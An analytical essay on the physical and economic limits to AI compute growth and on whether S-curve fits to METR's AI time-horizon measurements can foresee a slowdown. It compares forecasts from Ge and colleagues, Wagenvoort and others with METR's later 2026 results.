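Recent forecasts agree more on what would slow growth than on when it would slow. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects growth to continue to 2030 and lists a change in investors' mood, tighter regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. Another Epoch AI article, from 2025, expects longer lead times to slow the growth of compute, because larger projects take longer to build and investors must commit money before seeing what the previous generation can earn. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so progress that recently took six years would take 20 to 25. On a logarithmic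 scale, dividing fourfold annual growth by 3.5 gives about 1.5-fold a year, which is the pace of hardware improvement alone. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect the length of tasks that AI can complete.

| Limit | When it is reached on recent trends | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connections, packaging and memory | Already | New lines and factories, in 2 to 10 years |
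| Public human text | About 2029 | Images, video and generated data |
| Capital (10% of US GDP) | About 2030 | Faster growth of the whole economy |
| Light delay between distant sites | About 2033 | Larger batches or sites closer together |
| Energy floor of silicon | 2036 to 2049 | A different device or reversible logic |

The only physical limits are signal delay from the speed of light and the minimum energy per operation, and both have well-known ways around them in principle. The supply of training text is now limited largely by cost. Capital limits how fast compute can grow but not its eventual amount, because the capital available rises with the economy.

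In late 2026 the limit on growth is a shortage of equipment and connected sites. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, according to Fitzgerald, and Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for AI output was growing much faster than supply. In 2024 Epoch AI had expected power to run short first and chips second. Both are now scarce, and it is hard to say which shortage matters more, because a company that lacks either can't use the other. New factories and power lines can ease both shortages in time for the larger spending planned for 2027 and 2028. If spending then levels off as analysts forecast, capital becomes the limit, and the yearly growth of training compute falls from at least fourfold towards 1.5-fold around the end of the decade.

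## Can an S-curve in AI progress be recognised before it bends?

If spending on chips levels off around the end of the decade, AI progress may slow with it. Forecasters could try to predict the slowdown earlier by fitting an S-curve to the abilities of past models, but they would have to estimate the curve's ceiling, and data from the first part of an S-curve contain very little information about it.

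### Why early data barely constrain the ceiling

When a logistic curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate is only 5% below its initial value. A forecaster has to measure this fall to find the ceiling. In the table below, growth starts at 30% a year. The last column gives the ceilings a forecaster would calculate after misjudging the fall by one percentage point in either direction.

| Penetration | Growth rate per year | True ceiling, times present level | Calculated ceiling, times present level |
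|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5% | 20 | 12 to 60 |
| 10% | 27% | 10 | 7.5 to 15 |
| 23% | 23.1% | 4.3 | 3.8 to 5.1 |
| 50% | 15% | 2 | 1.9 to 2.1 |

Fitting the curve by computer has the same problem. For a trial ceiling M, a program can transform each value X into ln(X / (M − X)), which turns a logistic curve into a straight line. While X is much smaller than M, the transformed value is nearly ln X − ln M. A higher ceiling then just shifts the line downward, and a later midpoint compensates for the shift. Many combinations of ceiling and midpoint therefore fit the data almost equally well.

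*Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994) measured the effect with some 35,000 fits to simulated data. If the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the ceiling was uncertain by less than 20%, at 90% confidence. The uncertainty was much larger when the data covered less of the curve. Modis used this study to give a 75% uncertainty for the ceiling of his long-run population curve, which he described as 23% complete. That puts the ceiling between 1.1 and 7.6 times the present level.

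The population curve is far less complete than Modis states. The six billion people alive in 2000 were about 0.3% of his ceiling of 1.75 trillion, so the uncertainty must be much larger than 75%.

In an Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that early fits also tend to err in one direction. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 logistic curves with moderate noise for each stage of growth and fitted S-curves to the early part of each curve. The table gives the results for data that stop at 5% of the true ceiling.

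| Fitting method | Median fitted ceiling, share of true ceiling | Middle half of the fits |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line after the transformation above | 40% | 20% to 55% |
| Least squares on the raw values | 70% | 20% to 2,000% |
| Straight line, with Wagenvoort's correction | about 100% | 60% to 125% |

The typical fitted ceiling stayed too low until the data covered 30% to 40% of the curve. The bias also appeared with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve whose growth peaks earlier, at 37% of the ceiling. The fitted growth rate was hardly biased, because it depends on the slope, which is visible from the start. An early fit can therefore describe current growth well and still put the ceiling far too low.

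Wagenvoort's correction uses the estimated growth rate and noise to simulate new curves, measures how far fits to those curves underestimate the ceiling, and raises the original ceiling accordingly. The correction works only if the forecaster knows what kind of noise the data contain. Modis's simpler remedy for the same bias is to make several fits with different weights on the data points and keep the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. His method leaves much to the forecaster's judgement.

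Wagenvoort cites studies showing that the IEA's forecasts consistently underestimated the growth of solar and wind power. The agency uses detailed energy models for its forecasts, so bias in fitted S-curves can't be the direct cause. But S-curves have not been reliable for solar power either. When other researchers fitted them to different stretches of the solar record, the forecasts varied widely.

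With the correction, Wagenvoort projects about 9,000 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030, up from 1,852 in 2024. The IEA's 2023 net-zero emissions scenario has 6,699. Wagenvoort presents the higher figure as an illustration, because the solar data are about five times as noisy as the main simulations. A later chapter of the thesis uses 120 historical technologies to forecast solar output in 2050 and gives a 90% range of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, a 36-fold spread even with 50 years of data.

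### An S-curve for AI time horizons

The problem came up for AI in early 2026, in a dispute over data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model it then fits

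P(success) = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. Unlike a test score, which can't exceed 100%, a time horizon has no fixed maximum, so it can in principle show exponential growth for as long as the growth lasts. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also fitted an S-curve, which put the inflection point far in the future.

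Ge and colleagues repeated the exercise in February 2026 with newer data and a different measure of error, and estimated that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. They used the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They also fitted a two-part model that multiplies the base model's ability by the gain from reasoning, which means training a model to work through a problem in steps. With an S-curve for each part, the base model passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

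| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. Ge and colleagues give no unit, but it must be minutes, because 18 hours would be several times longer than any horizon in the data.

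The single S-curve's error is less than a tenth of the exponential's, but the comparison is unfair to the exponential, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. It uses squared error in minutes, which gives the newest models most of the weight. METR originally estimated horizons of 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 173 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so a 10% miss adds about 0.3 to the sum of squared errors for GPT-4 and about 300 for the newer model. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts the same for every model. The S-curve also has three adjustable constants, while the exponential has two.

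A logistic curve with the proposed inflection date that passes through the newest model's 173 minutes would put GPT-4's horizon at only seconds. That is more than five minutes too low, but the error adds only about 2 to the mean squared error. The curve therefore mainly describes the models released since late 2024 and is little evidence of whether growth since 2019 was exponential.

Those newest estimates are also the least certain. METR's 95% range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 81 to 411 minutes. An S-curve that misses the estimates by only five minutes on average is fitting noise as well as progress. Ge and colleagues used least squares on raw values, the method that gave by far the widest spread in Wagenvoort's simulations.

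### The implied ceiling

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so the ceiling can be estimated from the date of that point, 6 June 2025. The nearest models in the data are OpenAI's o3, from April, with a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, with 109. Interpolating between them gives about 103 minutes at the inflection point, and so a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours. Even a Gompertz curve with the same value there would have a ceiling of only 4.7 hours.

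On 29 January 2026, eleven days before the date on the preprint by Ge and colleagues, METR listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the original tasks, already above both levels. The range for that estimate, 110 to 1,268 minutes, included the ceiling, so this one result didn't rule out the S-curve.

METR published that figure when it revised its task set. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly to include more long tasks and fix confusing or faulty ones.

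| | Original task set | Task set of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

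On the new tasks, GPT-5, released in August 2025, already exceeded the ceiling of 206 minutes. Recent growth also looked faster, because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different trends. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR calculated it using the old estimates for pre-2023 models.

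According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), within weeks models could do almost all of the tasks in the revised set. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. A test with so few unsolved tasks can't distinguish fast growth from a slowdown.

In November 2026 METR published results that included much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table compares the 27-hour horizon with several forecasts. The exponential forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025.

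| Basis of the forecast | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ceiling of the single S-curve | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 37 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 92 hours |
| METR's highest estimate | 27 hours |

The single S-curve forecast was too low by a factor of eight. The exponential forecasts did better, but the two faster ones were well above the result. The result is only a little more than twice the early 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6, which would suggest a doubling time of about eight months. But METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies that the horizon roughly quintupled over the same period. The two horizons come from different task sets, so comparing them doesn't show whether growth sped up or slowed down during 2026.

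Individual forecasters had the same difficulty. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March that forecast looked much too low, but METR's highest estimate in November was close to 24 hours.

The two-part model did better than the single S-curve. Its projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, when the horizon would be roughly 5.4 hours on the old seven-month trend. By then both parts would have been past their inflection points, so each could at most double, and the horizon could at most quadruple to about 21 hours. METR's figure of 27 hours is above this limit, but because the tasks changed, the gap is too small to refute the model.

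The single S-curve failed because its ceiling was far too low, an error that Wagenvoort's simulations show is typical of early fits. The error couldn't be detected from how closely the curve fit the data used to build it. But this failure doesn't show that growth will stay exponential, since a ceiling of 100 hours, for example, would be compatible with everything METR has measured. Ge and colleagues presented their curves as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a firm forecast, and asked for a comparison with later data.

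Defenders of the S-curve could say that another breakthrough as important as reasoning explains the growth in 2026. Unless they specify in advance what counts as such a breakthrough, this defence is as hard to test as an unrestricted many-paradigms reply.

### How reliable is the time horizon?

Doubts about METR's measure may concern the level of the horizons or the shape of the curve. METR averages the times of successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same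 factor leaves the growth rate unchanged.

Even an error by a factor of 2.3 would only reduce METR's 27 hours to about 12, still more than three times the ceiling of 3.4 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, a bias that would matter more for the trend. If it did, their times would make those tasks look too short, so the newest models' true horizons would be longer, and growth faster, than METR estimated.

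Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data on 228 tasks and 26 models to examine whether a task's difficulty for AI rises in regular proportion to the time it takes people. Fithian found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

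On METR's revised tasks, the time horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Much of that growth was in the easy range, so it overstates the improvement in ability. The growth since then has been above 30 minutes, where Fithian's result gives no reason to discount it.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability can show whether AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall, because none has a scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as on a thermometer.

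The choice of scale affects the inflection point more than the ceiling. On a logarithmic scale, METR's exponential trend in time horizon becomes a straight line, while a logistic curve becomes less steep from the start and has no inflection point. But if the horizon stops rising at 3.4 hours, it stops on both scales. The implied ceiling was therefore a better test of the S-curve than the inflection date of 6 June 2025.

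METR's main trend also covers only tasks with checkable answers. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. Companies can train models with reinforcement learning more easily where a computer can check the result, so ability in mathematics and programming may keep growing after other abilities slow down, or may slow down first. A single S-curve for "AI progress" would not show such differences.

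### Signs of a slowdown elsewhere

Other measures from late 2026 show no bend either, though only some show progress speeding up. Most surprisingly, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated for METR that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026. At the new rate, it falls as much in seven months as it did in the four years before that February.

The usual scaling laws predict a slowdown. They describe loss as

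L = E + A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. If compute grows by a constant factor each year, the second term shrinks by a constant percentage, so the loss falls by a smaller amount each year. A faster fall therefore requires faster growth in compute, better methods or better data. OpenAI's figures don't separate these causes. They also cover one company and one kind of text over less than a year of rapid progress.

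Pretraining loss can't fall below a floor, E, so it must eventually stop falling. But nobody knows exactly how high that floor is, so its existence doesn't contradict the suggestion in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its internal index of AI ability had risen at a constant rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, senior Google DeepMind executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in recent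 gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

METR found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

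### A certain bend with an uncertain date

Forecasters debating online agree that exponential growth must end, but disagree about whether a model should include the bend when nobody can date it. Critics of exponential charts argue that leaving it out is also a forecast, and one that is certain to be wrong in the long run. People who see only the rising line may invest or plan as if it had no end. The critics want modellers to give at least a rough range for the ceiling and the midpoint.

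Defenders of exponential charts answer that an exponential is a local approximation. An engineer can treat a spring's force as proportional to its stretch without knowing where the spring will break. A fitted S-curve adds a ceiling, but if that ceiling comes mostly from noise, the forecast looks more precise without being more accurate. They also complain that people who draw an S-curve usually put the present near its midpoint, where only a factor of two in growth remains, though it could just as well be at 1% of the ceiling, where a factor of 100 remains. For example, the midpoint of Ge and colleagues' S-curve came less than six months before the newest model in the data.

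The comparison with a spring is limited because a spring stays within its safe range unless someone pulls harder, whereas exponential growth leaves any safe range by itself. A thousandfold headroom lasts only ten doublings, or three years at the doubling rate METR currently reports. An exponential forecast can therefore be reasonable for the next year but unreasonable for the next decade.

Forecasters can also predict a slowdown from its cause, without fitting a curve. In early 2026 some expected growth in time horizons to return to the older seven-month doubling during 2026 or 2027. They reasoned that reinforcement learning had started from a small share of training compute, so companies could increase it very quickly, but only until it took up a large share. METR's November report shows no such slowdown yet. Researchers can at least test this forecast by measuring the share of compute that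 goes to reinforcement learning, as well as the horizon itself. Shortages of power, chips and capital are similar reasons to expect a bend, though the dates are equally uncertain.

METR's margin of error gives an idea of how much warning a fitted trend could provide. For its doubling time of 131 days since 2023, the 95% range was 107 to 161 days. A slowdown would have to lengthen the doubling time by about 23%, to the top of that range, to stand out clearly. On a logistic curve, that happens at 19% of the ceiling. If growth began with METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the inflection point would follow seven to eight months later. The actual warning would probably be shorter, because METR estimates the trend from several years of models, and a change in the newest ones affects the estimate only gradually.
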